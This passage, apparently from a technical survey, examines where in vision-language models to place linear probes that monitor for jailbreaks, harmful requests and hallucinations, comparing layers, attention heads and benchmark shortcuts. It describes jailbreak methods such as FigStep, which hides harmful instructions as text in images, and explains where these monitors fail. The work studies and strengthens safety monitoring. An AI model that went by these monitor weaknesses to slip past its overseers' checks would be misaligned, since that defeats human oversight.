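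The choice of questions also widens the gap. The researchers kept only questions that the smaller Qwen2.5-VL 3B had answered incorrectly, which removed 78% of the samples. Many of the remaining questions are probably also hard for the 32B model, which belongs to the same family, so its accuracy on ordinary document questions should be higher than these figures.

This selection could even help the probe. If a small model gets every retained yes-or-no question wrong, the correct answer is always the opposite of the small model's answer. A probe could then do well by detecting the tempting answer and predicting the other one. This is most plausible for the chart questions, which come from FigureQA, a dataset that contains only yes-or-no questions. The probe did worst on that task, so the effect there can't be very large.

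Reporting the best of 64 layers also inflates accuracy by chance, but only slightly with test sets this large. For the chart questions, the standard error of one accuracy figure is about 0.6 points. Even if the errors were independent across layers, choosing the maximum would add less than 1.5 points on average, well below the gap of 7.1 points.

Kawasaki and colleagues also trained only some of the layers. On visual attributes, training layers 13 to 43 raised the accuracy of the model's answers to 93.2%, slightly higher than training all layers did. Training layers 44 to 63 left it at 68.6%. This supports the idea that the middle layers matter for the answer. The second result is odd, though, because if a single linear classifier can extract the label, twenty trainable layers should be able to learn to do so too. The very low learning rate, 0.000001, may have limited what the upper layers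 could learn.

### When the correct count gives way to the familiar one

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied where in the decoder a wrong answer overtakes a readable correct one. They used 197 pairs of images from the VLMBias dataset. One image in each pair is normal and the other shows an unusual count, such as three legs on an ostrich. Both images come with the same question, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

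Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit.

The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, on the final prompt token at each of the model's 36 layers to predict a count from one to nine. The training images were ordinary photographs from another dataset, PixMo-Count, and the test split shared no images with the training split. On these photographs, the probes' accuracy rose sharply after layer 16.

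Zhou and colleagues then applied the probes to the edited images. The probes often gave the correct count a high probability in the middle layers, but increasingly favored the familiar count in the late layers. When the model answered with the familiar count, the correct count had a probability above 50% in at least one intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. These figures include only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on ordinary photographs.

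A monitor would catch fewer errors than these percentages suggest. The layer where the correct count stands out can differ from image to image, but a deployed probe normally reads a fixed layer. The example curves in the appendix fluctuate a lot, so with many layers to choose from, some will cross 50% by chance.

The training data also make the late layers hard to interpret. The researchers used only photographs in which the model had counted the legs correctly, so the true count always matched the model's answer. A probe in a late layer may therefore have learned to read the answer the model is about to give. Its preference for two legs would then show that the model is about to answer "2", but not that the correct count can no longer be read from that layer. To distinguish the true count from the model's answer, a developer needs training examples on which the model is wrong.

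Zhou and colleagues tested where in the decoder the count read by the probe begins to matter for the output. For each pair of images, they measured how much the edit moved the probe toward the new count and how much it moved the model's output scores in the same direction. A one-standard-deviation shift in the probe, averaged over layers 12 to 23, went with a shift of only 0.12 in the output scores. For layers 24 to 35, the output shift was 0.88. The probe and output became steadily linked 71% of the way through this model, 59% through Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 77% through LLaVA-1.6 with a Mistral decoder.

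In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the researchers also tested the causal effect of the final prompt token's state on the output. They ran the model on the normal image but replaced that state at one layer with the corresponding state from the edited image. At the last layer, this shifted the output scores by 0.301 on average, which is the full effect of the edit. Replacing the state after layer 26 produced 22% of this shift, and replacing it after layer 27 produced 74%. Nearly all of the increase came from the attention step in layer 27. One likely reason earlier replacements had so little effect is that the final prompt token can still attend to the normal image's states in later layers.

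These results suggest that the best depth for a monitor's probe depends on the label. Middle layers are better for detecting what is in the image when the model might ignore it, while late layers are better for predicting what the model will answer.

### A refusal score for each layer

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for jailbreaks without training a probe on labeled requests. They assumed that a VLM's hidden states move toward refusal words when a request is harmful, even if the model then complies.

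They first gave the model harmful requests with images and collected common words from its refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". They then multiplied the hidden states at the final prompt token by the output matrix W at every layer, which gives a score for each vocabulary entry as if that layer were the last. They added any refusal-related entries among the five highest-scoring to the list, and repeated this until they found few new ones. The published list has 20 entries, including "illegal", "alarm" and "unfortunately".

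The refusal vector r has one number for each vocabulary entry, with 1 for the entries on the list and 0 for all others. The score of layer l is the cosine similarity between this vector and the layer's vocabulary scores z = W·h(M+N, l):

F(l) = (z · r) / (‖z‖ ‖r‖)

The numerator sums the scores of the refusal words. It equals (Wᵀr)·h, so it is a linear probe whose weights come from the output matrix instead of training. The denominator corrects for the overall size of the scores.

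To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues calculated the difference between the average F(l) for six harmful prompts and for six harmless ones at each layer. They kept the range between the first and last layers where this difference was larger than in the decoder's final layer. For LLaVA-1.6 with a 32-layer 7B Vicuna decoder, this range is layers 16 to 29. The monitor combines the scores in this range by calculating the area under the F(l) curve.

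The effect of the layer choice was large. The table shows the AUROC for three sets of attacks mixed with ordinary requests.

| Layers in the score | FigStep, text only | FigStep, images | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected range | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |
| All layers | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
| All except the selected range | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |

On FigStep's attacks, which put a harmful instruction into an image as text, including all the layers reduced the AUROC from 0.830 to 0.640. Adding layers can therefore hurt performance if many of them carry no signal. The selected range could never include the final layer, because each boundary has to outperform it, so the selection provides little evidence about that layer. However, the test results show that the range works on requests beyond the twelve prompts.

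In LLaVA-1.6, harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24. Jiang and colleagues judged this from a two-dimensional plot. The plot is evidence that the two groups separate at these layers, but only weak evidence of which group lies further toward refusal, because their description is inconsistent on that point.

They also found that the refusal signal peaks later when an attack disguises its request, and later still when the attack includes a generated image. Attacks with later peaks were also more successful. A developer who chooses a layer using text-only requests might therefore choose one that is too early for requests with images. But images don't generally cause the delay, because direct harmful requests had stronger refusal scores than disguised ones at every layer, with or without an image.

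The matrix W is meant for the last layer, so a low score at an early layer of this curve may only mean that the state isn't yet in a form that W can translate into words. A trained probe might already separate the requests at that layer.

### Do the middle layers separate harmful requests better?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) claim in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* that VLMs distinguish harmful from harmless inputs better in their middle layers than in their deep ones. They plotted the final prompt token's states for three sets of harmful requests and three sets of ordinary questions using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbors together. In MiniGPT-v2-7B, the two groups were mixed in the early layers, formed separate clusters around layer 15, and mixed again in the deeper layers.

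The same study gives some support to the next-token hypothesis. Wang and colleagues translated each layer's state into its five most likely vocabulary entries and counted how many were readable words. The share of readable words fluctuated at first, then rose steadily after layer 15 in MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5 and after layer 18 in Qwen-VL. In MiniGPT-v2, the share rose as the clusters began to mix. This timing fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that one change caused the other.

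A t-SNE plot is a poor substitute for a layer sweep, because two groups can overlap on the plot and still be separable along a direction it doesn't preserve. In the paper, a linear probe on MiniGPT-v2's output scores, which are a linear function of the last hidden state, correctly classified 98.7% of MM-SafetyBench, all of FigStep, and at least 99% of two of the harmless datasets. It did less well on VLGuard, a mixed safety dataset (86.8%), and on the harmless questions of MM-Vet (69.7%). The last layer therefore still contains a strong linear signal, at least for telling these datasets apart.

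Wang and colleagues improved the last-layer probe by using the state at layer 15 to change the state at layer 13 and then running the rest of the decoder. On VLGuard, accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.4% for MiniGPT-v2 and from 59.2% to 94.4% for LLaVA-1.5. This suggests that the middle layers hold useful information, but the method changes the activations. A simpler test of their claim would be to train the same linear probe on the unmodified states at layer 15 and at the last layer.

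### Peak depth as a fraction of the decoder

Researchers often convert layer numbers to fractions of total depth so they can compare models with different numbers of layers. In a model with L layers numbered from zero, layer l has a depth of l / (L − 1), so the first layer is at 0 and the last is at 1.

*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B with probes that predict which of seven types of task the model is working on. The probes read pooled states instead of the final prompt token. Accuracy stayed below 40% up to layer 11, reached 99.37% at layer 21, and then stayed level or fell slightly. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) covers text-only models, but it is useful for comparison because it applies the same method to several models and datasets.

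| What the method detects | Model (layers) | Layer | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of task, best probe | Qwen3-VL-8B (36) | 21 | 0.60 |
| Harmful requests, clearest clusters | MiniGPT-v2-7B (32) | about 15 | 0.48 |
| Jailbreaks, best separation by refusal words | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B (32) | 22–24 | 0.71–0.77 |
| Hallucination in text, three language benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 14–17 | 0.45–0.55 |
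| Hallucination in text, synthetic benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 28 | 0.90 |
| Document questions, sharp rises | Qwen2.5-VL-32B (64) | 12–13 and 43–44 | 0.19–0.21 and 0.68–0.70 |
| Object counts, start of the sharp rise | Qwen2.5-VL-3B (36) | 16 | 0.46 |

The last two rows give the depth of a rise rather than a peak. In the other rows, the best depths range from 0.45 to 0.90, but the studies use different models and measure different things. Averaging these depths into one recommendation would hide those differences.

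Using the same fraction of decoder depth in a different model can place the probe before a sharp rise in accuracy. For example, applying the 0.60 from Qwen3-VL-8B to Qwen2.5-VL-32B gives layer 38, which is several layers before the second sharp rise on the document questions. The blinker probes in the driving-scene study improved even more abruptly, so a small error in depth can determine whether a probe works at all.

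The best layer also changes with the dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, the hallucination probe peaked at layer 14 on one benchmark of natural questions and at layer 17 on another. On the synthetic benchmark, several late layers tied at an AUROC of 1.000, so the reported peak at layer 28 is arbitrary. When layers tie like this, a developer can choose among them for other reasons, such as how well each works on new data.

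Differences in layer numbering also affect such comparisons. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of how VLMs combine facts into an answer, counts the decoder's input as hidden state 0, so its hidden state 22 is the output of layer 21 in Zhou and colleagues' numbering.

As with the best patch in the diagram study, the highest point on a layer curve usually overestimates that layer's true accuracy. Suppose all 36 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 85%, and the test set has 200 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 90% on average, despite being no better than the others. Neighboring layers usually make similar errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

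*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* avoids the problem with nested evaluation. The researchers split the data into five parts and hold out each in turn. They divide the remaining data into four parts to choose the layer, then test the chosen probe on the held-out part. They describe the peaks of their ordinary layer curves as summaries of a search, not as estimates of performance on new data.

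The scale of the activations can also distort a curve. If the states in a late layer are ten times as large as in an early one, a ridge probe needs weights only a tenth as large to produce the same scores, so the penalty λ‖w‖² is a hundred times smaller. A sweep with the same λ at every layer therefore regularizes the late probes much less, which can move the apparent peak when training data are scarce. Rescaling each dimension to the same spread at every layer prevents this, provided the scale is set using only the training data.

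## Several sites at once, and units smaller than a layer

Accuracy peaks at different depths for different labels, so a monitor could read several layers at once. It could also read a small part of a layer, such as a single attention head. Either way, the developer has more to choose and fit, which is risky with only a few thousand labeled examples.

### Ways to combine layers

Take a decoder with 36 layers of width 4,096, and let h_l be the state at the final prompt token after layer l.

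**Concatenation** joins the 36 vectors end to end, as the driving-scene study did with two token positions. A linear probe then has separate weights for every layer:

s = w₁·h₁ + … + w₃₆·h₃₆ + b

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use this form for the multi-layer version of Anthropic's text-only jailbreak probes.

**Averaging the hidden states** across layers keeps a single set of weights, so it works only if the label has a similar direction at every layer. It also favors early layers. Each layer adds to the state it receives, so a signal that first appears at layer 21 is in 16 of the 36 states and enters the average at 44% of its strength, while a signal that first appears at the last layer enters at 3%.

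**Averaging the scores** of separate probes gives the same kind of function as training one probe on concatenated activations, but each probe is trained independently. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) average probe scores to detect lies in text-only models. They read six layers between 30% and 90% of the depth and drop any layer whose training loss is 0.6 or more (guessing would give 0.69). They trained on about 153,000 transcripts. With only a few thousand, training loss can be low even at a useless layer, so a developer should apply the cutoff to validation loss instead.

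**Learned layer weights** replace the plain average with a weighted average, whose weights α_l are positive and sum to one. The weights can depend on the input. The largest probe Hollinsworth and colleagues trained is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers.

| Method | Score | Parameters | Overfitting with a few thousand examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | w·h_l + b | 4,097 | already possible |
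| Concatenation | Σ w_l·h_l + b | 147,457 | highest risk |
| Average of states | w·(Σ h_l / 36) + b | 4,097 | as for one layer |
| Average of scores | Σ (w_l·h_l + b_l) / 36 | 147,492 | as for one layer, partly averaged out |
| Learned weights on states | w·(Σ α_l h_l) + b | 4,133 | slightly above one layer |
| Learned weights on scores | Σ α_l (w_l·h_l + b_l) | 147,528 | low if held-out data set the α_l |

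Without a penalty on its weights, even the single-layer probe can fit any labels on 4,097 examples, and almost any random labels on 5,000, unless some of the vectors are redundant. At 10,000 examples, it can no longer fit random labels, but a concatenated probe still can.

The differences in scale that can distort a layer sweep also affect a ridge probe trained on concatenated layers. Layers with larger states dominate the fit unless the developer rescales every layer to the same spread.

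How much averaging helps depends on whether the layers make different errors. Suppose each of K probes separates the classes by δ standard deviations, and the noise in any two scores has a correlation of ρ. The average score then has a separation of

d = δ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With δ = 2, one probe has an AUROC of 0.92. Averaging 36 probes raises this to 0.98 if their correlation ρ is 0.5, but only to 0.93 if ρ is 0.9. The higher correlation is more realistic because neighboring layers share most of their state. A very different detector may add more, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes complement a separately fine-tuned classifier. Including layers without a signal makes detection worse, as it did in HiddenDetect.

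### What a layer adds up

A decoder layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and neurons to the state it receives. With normalization omitted:

h_l = h_{l−1} + Σᵢ Oᵢaᵢ + Σₘ gₘvₘ

An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer, each with its own weights over earlier positions. Its output aᵢ is a short vector, often of 128 numbers, and the matrix Oᵢ maps it to the decoder's width. A neuron is one unit in the feed-forward network, with a single activation gₘ that scales a fixed vector vₘ.

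The hidden state contains only the sum of the attention heads' outputs and everything else written to it. If one head carries a clear signal and the others add noise in the same direction, the signal can be hard to detect in the sum, and a probe on that head's output would do better. But a head's output lacks what earlier layers wrote to the hidden state, unless the head copies it.

A **sparse autoencoder** splits the total in another way. It is a two-layer network that reconstructs a hidden state from a small number of active features:

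f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣf, where the second term keeps most features at zero. Each feature has a direction in W_d and, researchers hope, corresponds to one recognizable concept. Training needs no labels, although a probe on the features still does.

Rajaram and colleagues trained such networks on LLaVA-NeXT at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, using 1.5 billion image and text tokens. Each has about 32,000 features, of which around five are active at a time. The model's accuracy on question-answering benchmarks fell only slightly when they replaced the image tokens' states with the networks' reconstructions, but it fell almost to chance when they replaced the states at every position. They suspect the networks' training data, mostly captions, was too unlike the benchmark questions. A probe on these features might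 therefore work at image tokens but miss important information at the final prompt token.

One feature may not be enough for one concept either. Rajaram and colleagues needed about 20 features to reproduce most of the effect of a direction that changes which object the model describes. These experiments tested reconstruction and steering, not whether the features make better probe inputs than the hidden state they come from.

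### Detectors built from attention heads

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a detector for malicious requests from a few attention heads. They trained a separate linear probe on every head in the decoder at the final prompt token. More than half the heads reached 80% accuracy with 10% of their MM-SafetyBench data for training, but only a small group did with 0.1%. The researchers call this group safety heads. The detector concatenates the outputs of the best heads and applies logistic regression. With 32 heads of 128 numbers each, it has 4,097 parameters, the same as a linear probe on one hidden state of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

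They also tried other inputs on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Heads and position | MM-SafetyBench | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, best 16 heads | 94.0 | 50.0 |
| Decoder, average over the prompt | 67.1 | 90.4 |
| Decoder, final prompt token | 95.4 | 98.4 |
| Decoder, last generation step | 89.6 | 92.1 |

In their version of MM-SafetyBench, malicious and harmless requests differ only in the image, so the vision encoder does almost as well as the decoder. On VLGuard, where the text matters too, the vision encoder performs at chance.

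The best number of heads depends on the test data. As Zheng and colleagues added heads, their detector's accuracy kept rising on MM-SafetyBench, the source of its training data. On VLGuard, which was not used in training, accuracy peaked at 16 to 40 heads and then fell. A developer who tests only on data from the training source would therefore choose too many heads for new kinds of data.

In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) found something similar in text-only models. They average the probabilities from separate probes on 16 heads, which takes only 2,064 parameters when each head outputs 128 numbers. As they added heads, accuracy rose quickly to a peak, then leveled off in instruction-tuned models and fell more clearly in models without safety training.

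Chance also inflates the best validation score more when a developer selects heads rather than layers, because there are more heads to choose from. Suppose every head and every layer of a model has a true accuracy of 80%, and the developer compares them on 200 validation examples. If the errors are independent, the best of 32 layers will score about 86% and the best of 1,024 heads about 89%. Zheng and colleagues and Song and colleagues had thousands of validation examples, so this effect is much smaller in their results.

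### VIB-Probe: all heads through a bottleneck

*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reads all the heads, rather than a selection, to detect hallucinations. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads of 128 numbers, so one token gives 131,072 inputs. A network with layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units compresses them. If it takes all the inputs at once, as the description suggests, its first layer alone has 134 million weights. The training set for M-HalDetect, one of the benchmarks, has only 2,560 model responses, each divided into several labeled segments.

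To limit overfitting, the method uses a variational information bottleneck. The network outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each of 256 dimensions. During training, it draws a random vector z from these normal distributions, and a linear classifier predicts the label from z. The loss is

loss = BCE(y, p̂) + β · ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ² − 1)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for assigning a low probability p̂ to the correct label y. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of z and a standard normal distribution. It is zero when every μᵢ is 0 and every σᵢ is 1, in which case z is pure noise and carries no information about the input. A dimension can carry information only by varying its mean or reducing its noise, and both increase the divergence. With μᵢ = 2 and σᵢ = 0.1, one dimension adds 3.8 to the divergence. At the highest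 β used in training, 0.0003, that adds 0.001 to the loss, so 256 such dimensions would add 0.29, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.69 for guessing. Training therefore favors keeping only information that improves the prediction. At inference, the probe uses the mean μ instead of a random draw.

The probe reads the last answer token on POPE and AMBER, and the last token of each sentence or labeled segment on M-HalDetect and COCO-Caption. For POPE and AMBER, Zhang and colleagues supplied both a right and a wrong answer to each question, so the probe can't infer the label from the question alone. But it therefore checks supplied answers instead of predicting the model's own mistakes. The captions for COCO-Caption all come from LLaVA-1.5-7B, even when the probe reads another model's activations.

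The next table gives the AUROC, averaged over MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. DHCP is an earlier detector that reads the attention weights between text and image.

| Benchmark | Output entropy | Last-layer hidden state | DHCP | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.781 | 0.939 | 0.951 | 0.959 |
| AMBER | 0.638 | 0.749 | 0.837 | 0.845 |
| M-HalDetect | 0.569 | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.867 |
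| COCO-Caption | 0.568 | 0.718 | 0.730 | 0.750 |

VIB-Probe beats the last-layer probe by 2 to 10 points on average, but DHCP comes within 2 points of VIB-Probe on every benchmark. On Qwen2.5-VL, the last-layer probe does slightly better than VIB-Probe on COCO-Caption (0.771 against 0.768). VIB-Probe's advantage over the last-layer probe is clearer when images are rotated, blurred or changed in brightness. For LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, these changes lowered AUROC from 0.965 to 0.888 with VIB-Probe and from 0.947 to 0.769 with the last-layer probe.

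The ablations suggest that much of the gain comes from the bottleneck rather than the additional layers. They use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scoring gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of positives, which is about 25% on M-HalDetect. The table shows results on that benchmark in percent.

| Probe | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer hidden state | 69.8 | 71.1 |
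| All heads, no bottleneck penalty | 71.9 | 67.3 |
| All heads, with bottleneck penalty | 82.4 | 80.8 |

Without the penalty, a probe that reads every head performs about as well as one that reads the last hidden state. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a last-layer probe with the same network and penalty, which would show how much the heads themselves add.

For LLaVA-1.5 on M-HalDetect, attention heads from layers 1 to 16 alone gave an AUPRC of 52.4%, heads from layers 17 to 32 gave 65.9%, and all of them together gave 82.4%. The early heads do badly alone but seem to add a lot when combined with the later ones. Yet the later half does worse than the single hidden state at the last layer. One possible reason is that this state also contains contributions from earlier layers and from the feed-forward networks. The settings may also have suited the full set of heads better than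 the subsets.

### Ranking single neurons

Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, rank neurons in order to suppress those associated with toxic output. For each neuron m and example i, they take the highest activation over all image and text tokens, and then calculate how well this one number separates toxic from harmless examples:

zₘ⁽ⁱ⁾ = maxₜ hₜ,ₘ⁽ⁱ⁾

AUROCₘ = AUROC(zₘ, y)

Their data contain 2,163 toxic responses to images and a harmless rewrite of each. They select every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 and report that the selected share is already high at this threshold. But about half of all neurons would pass even if none were related to toxicity. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they list 26,112 units in each of 32 layers, or about 836,000 in total. With that many candidates and this much data, a single unit would need an AUROC of about 0.55 to stand out from chance.

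The ranking is also of little use for finding where LLaVA responds to a toxic image. Both responses in a pair belong to the same image, and LLaVA processes the image before the text, so the activations at the image tokens are the same for both. Any difference in a neuron's peak must come from the text.

Wang and colleagues found that activations of the selected neurons were low before layer 10, and that suppression reduced them most in layers 10 to 25 of 32. This fits the middle-layer peaks in several layer sweeps, but activations can grow with depth for other reasons. Ruling those out would require a comparison with a matched set of random neurons.

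Suppressing neurons ranked on text-only data left a harmful rate of 6%, the same as with the image-text ranking. But with the text-only ranking, 161 of 313 responses were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 for the image-text ranking, so a ranking from text alone doesn't transfer cleanly to a VLM. SGM is a suppression method, so it provides no detection scores to compare with those of a hidden-state probe.

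### Combinations against the best single site

None of these VLM studies compares a combination with the best single hidden state when both are tuned on the same validation data. Zheng and colleagues compare heads only with other heads. Zhang and colleagues use the last layer as their single-layer baseline, although earlier layers often do better. They also describe no separate test set, so any tuning on the validation set would inflate the result. In the text-only study of lies, even the simplest probe averages several layers.

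Song and colleagues trained linear probes at 15 positions in every layer of a text-only Llama model, including heads, feed-forward networks and hidden states. The best heads gave the highest accuracy of any position, while the average over all heads gave the lowest. That supports selecting heads, at least for detecting jailbreaks in text.

A fair test on a VLM would train both probes on the same examples at the same token position. The developer would use the same validation data to choose the layer and penalty for the single-site probe and the layers or heads and penalty for the combined probe, then compare the two selected probes on a separate test set. The test set has to be fairly large. If the two probes' predictions differ on 6% of 1,000 test examples, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a one-point lead for the combined probe could easily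 be chance.

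## Labels that one modality gives away

Even a fair comparison of two probes can favor the wrong readout site if the test set is badly built. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a dish and asks either how to serve it or what it looks like. The combination is unsafe only if the food has spoiled and the user asks how to serve it. Safety is a joint label here because it depends on both the photograph and the request.

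| Photograph | Request | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Describe | safe |
| Fresh food | Serve | safe |
| Spoiled food | Describe | safe |
| Spoiled food | Serve | unsafe |

A dataset with only some of these four cells makes the label look simpler than it is. The next table gives the highest AUROC that a rule can reach from the picture, the request or both.

| Cells in the test set | Picture only | Request only | Both |
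|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh and spoiled food, always "serve" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Spoiled food only, both requests | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four cells | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

With the first test set, a probe on the image tokens can match or beat one on the final prompt token, as happened on VSCBench. A developer who chose the image tokens because of that result would get a monitor that gives the same score to a request to serve a spoiled dish and a request to describe it. With the second test set, a probe on the final prompt token scores very well, but so would a probe without access to the picture. Both test sets contain a unimodal shortcut, a regularity that lets a probe use one input to predict a label that is supposed to depend on both.

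### Image shortcuts in five benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues, who also ran the request swaps on image tokens, looked for such shortcuts in five public safety benchmarks. They first measured how uncertain the label remains once the image is known:

H(Y | I) = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · H(pᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of records that contain image i, N is the total number of records, and pᵢ is the share of image i's records that are unsafe. H(pᵢ) is the entropy in bits, which is 0 if all of an image's records have the same label and 1 if they are evenly split. In the four-cell food example, the entropy is 1 bit for the spoiled dish and 0 for the fresh dish, so the average is 0.5 bits.

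They also trained a linear classifier on simple color statistics of the images, without using a VLM at all.

| Benchmark | Records | Images | Images with several requests | H(Y \| I), bits | AUROC from pixel statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | 1,788 | 1,751 | 29 | 0.00 | 0.593 |
| MSSBench | 1,200 | 578 | 578 | 0.00 | 0.586 |
| MOSSBench, one subset | 76 | 76 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.895 |
| VLGuard | 1,558 | 999 | 557 | 0.716 | 0.989 |
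| MMSafeAware | 1,452 | 445 | 236 | 0.045 | 1.000 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all five benchmarks have an image-side shortcut, but the evidence differs between them. In MSSBench, every image occurs with several requests and its label never changes, so the request doesn't affect the label. In VSCBench and MOSSBench, zero label entropy per image is weak evidence, because an image that occurs only once has zero entropy by definition. Better evidence for VSCBench comes from the image-token probes, which had no access to the request and reached AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.899 on VSCBench and MSSBench images they had not been trained on.

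More than half of VLGuard's images occur with several requests, often with different labels. Zhang and colleagues themselves calculate that a rule that looks up each image can reach an AUROC of only 0.721 on these records. A pixel classifier can't score 0.989 on the same labels, so that figure probably describes how well it separates VLGuard's safe pictures from its unsafe ones. An image-only probe could not solve the whole benchmark, but the result is still a problem because color statistics shouldn't reveal whether a picture is dangerous.

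A probe can take two kinds of shortcut here. It might detect real danger in the image but ignore the request, because using the request wouldn't improve its benchmark score. Such a probe could still be useful for labels that depend on the image alone. Or it might detect something unrelated to danger, such as the typical colors of one image source, in which case it will fail as soon as the image source changes.

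### An independent audit

In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) found a shortcut of the second kind in MSSBench. In its chat portion, a rule that labels an image unsafe if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time. Of the seven commercial models they tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%. The rule works because the benchmark's creators took the safe images from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and the unsafe ones from the web.

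A classifier that uses image dimensions, file size, format and compression quality reaches an AUROC of 0.879, while the color statistics that Zhang and colleagues used gave only 0.586 on the same benchmark. One failed search for shortcuts therefore doesn't show that a dataset is free of them.

Barrios and Barrios also put all the images on a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel canvas and retested four models. The AUROC of the two best fell by only 0.013 and 0.006, so these models weren't relying on image size. But they hadn't been trained on MSSBench labels. A probe trained on those labels can learn any cue in the activations that predicts them, including traces of image size.

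Barrios and Barrios measured how much the request alone gives away the label. They removed the image and compared the probabilities that 14 open VLMs gave to the answers "UNSAFE" and "SAFE". On HoliSafe, where the two records in a pair share an image, this text-only score reached an AUROC of 0.914 with the best model. For seven of the 14 models, it did better than the score with the image. The models were not trained on the task, so a text-only probe trained on HoliSafe might score higher than they did.

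In MOSSBench, an item's section reveals its label, because all 300 items in one section are safe and all 244 in the other are unsafe. VSCBench did best, because image size predicted its labels correctly at most 51.3% of the time and the file classifier did so 53.2% of the time. The high scores of image-token probes on VSCBench therefore probably come from what the pictures show.

### The same photograph with two requests

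One way to remove image shortcuts is to use each photograph twice, with opposite labels. Zhang and colleagues did this with 198 photographs from MOSSBench for their image-token test.

To find out whether the picture contributes anything to the high scores at the final prompt token, they replaced every photograph with a plain gray canvas of the same size, to keep the number of image tokens unchanged, and trained new probes. The table shows the AUROC at the second of the four depths they tested (layer 11 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 7 in SmolVLM2-2.2B).

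| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, placeholder request | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Gray canvas, real request | 0.965 | 0.936 |
| Photograph and real request | 0.939 | 0.907 |

The probe did slightly better without the photograph at all four depths in both models. The difference was statistically clear in only five of the eight cases, so a safer reading is that the photograph added nothing.

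Text-only probes can identify the harmful requests even without obvious hazard words. Zhang and colleagues kept only the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 hazard-related terms, and the text-only probes still scored 0.976 and 0.973. They attribute these scores to differences in phrasing and in what the requests refer to. Some of the harmful requests may also be harmful whatever the picture shows, so a text-only probe would be correct to label them harmful.

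### Crossing scenes with requests

To block both kinds of shortcut, a dataset needs all four cells. Zhang and colleagues built one from 300 MSSBench cases. Each case supplies a safe scene, a hazardous scene and two action requests, which are dangerous only in the hazardous scene. They added observation requests, which only ask for a description of the picture, from a list of eight. This gave 600 groups of four records:

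| | Observation request | Action request |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe scene** | safe | safe |
| **Hazardous scene** | safe | unsafe |

Their main measure is the share of groups in which the probe gives the unsafe record the highest score. Random guessing would achieve 0.25.

A text-only rule can reach at most 0.5 because it gives the same score to both records with the action request. At best, those two tie for first place, and breaking the tie at random picks the unsafe one half the time. An image-only rule has the same limit because it gives the same score to both records with the hazardous scene.

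The limit is higher for pooled AUROC, which compares unsafe and safe records across all groups. Suppose a text-only rule scores every action request above every observation request. Two thirds of the safe records have observation requests, and the unsafe records outscore all of them. The other third have the same action requests as the unsafe records, so their scores follow the same distribution and the unsafe records win half of the comparisons. This gives

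AUROC = ⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · ½ = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

The same calculation applies to an image-only rule, with hazardous scenes in place of action requests. A probe can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.83 on this kind of data without access to the image.

The next table shows how often each probe ranked the unsafe record first. The "concatenated" probe receives two states from separate runs, one with the photograph and a placeholder request, and the other with the gray canvas and the real request.

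| Input to the probe | Qwen3-VL-8B, second depth | Qwen3-VL-8B, last depth | SmolVLM2-2.2B, second depth | SmolVLM2-2.2B, last depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.468 | at most 0.5 | 0.433 | at most 0.5 |
| Text only | 0.486 | at most 0.5 | 0.500 | at most 0.5 |
| Concatenated | 0.930 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.803 |
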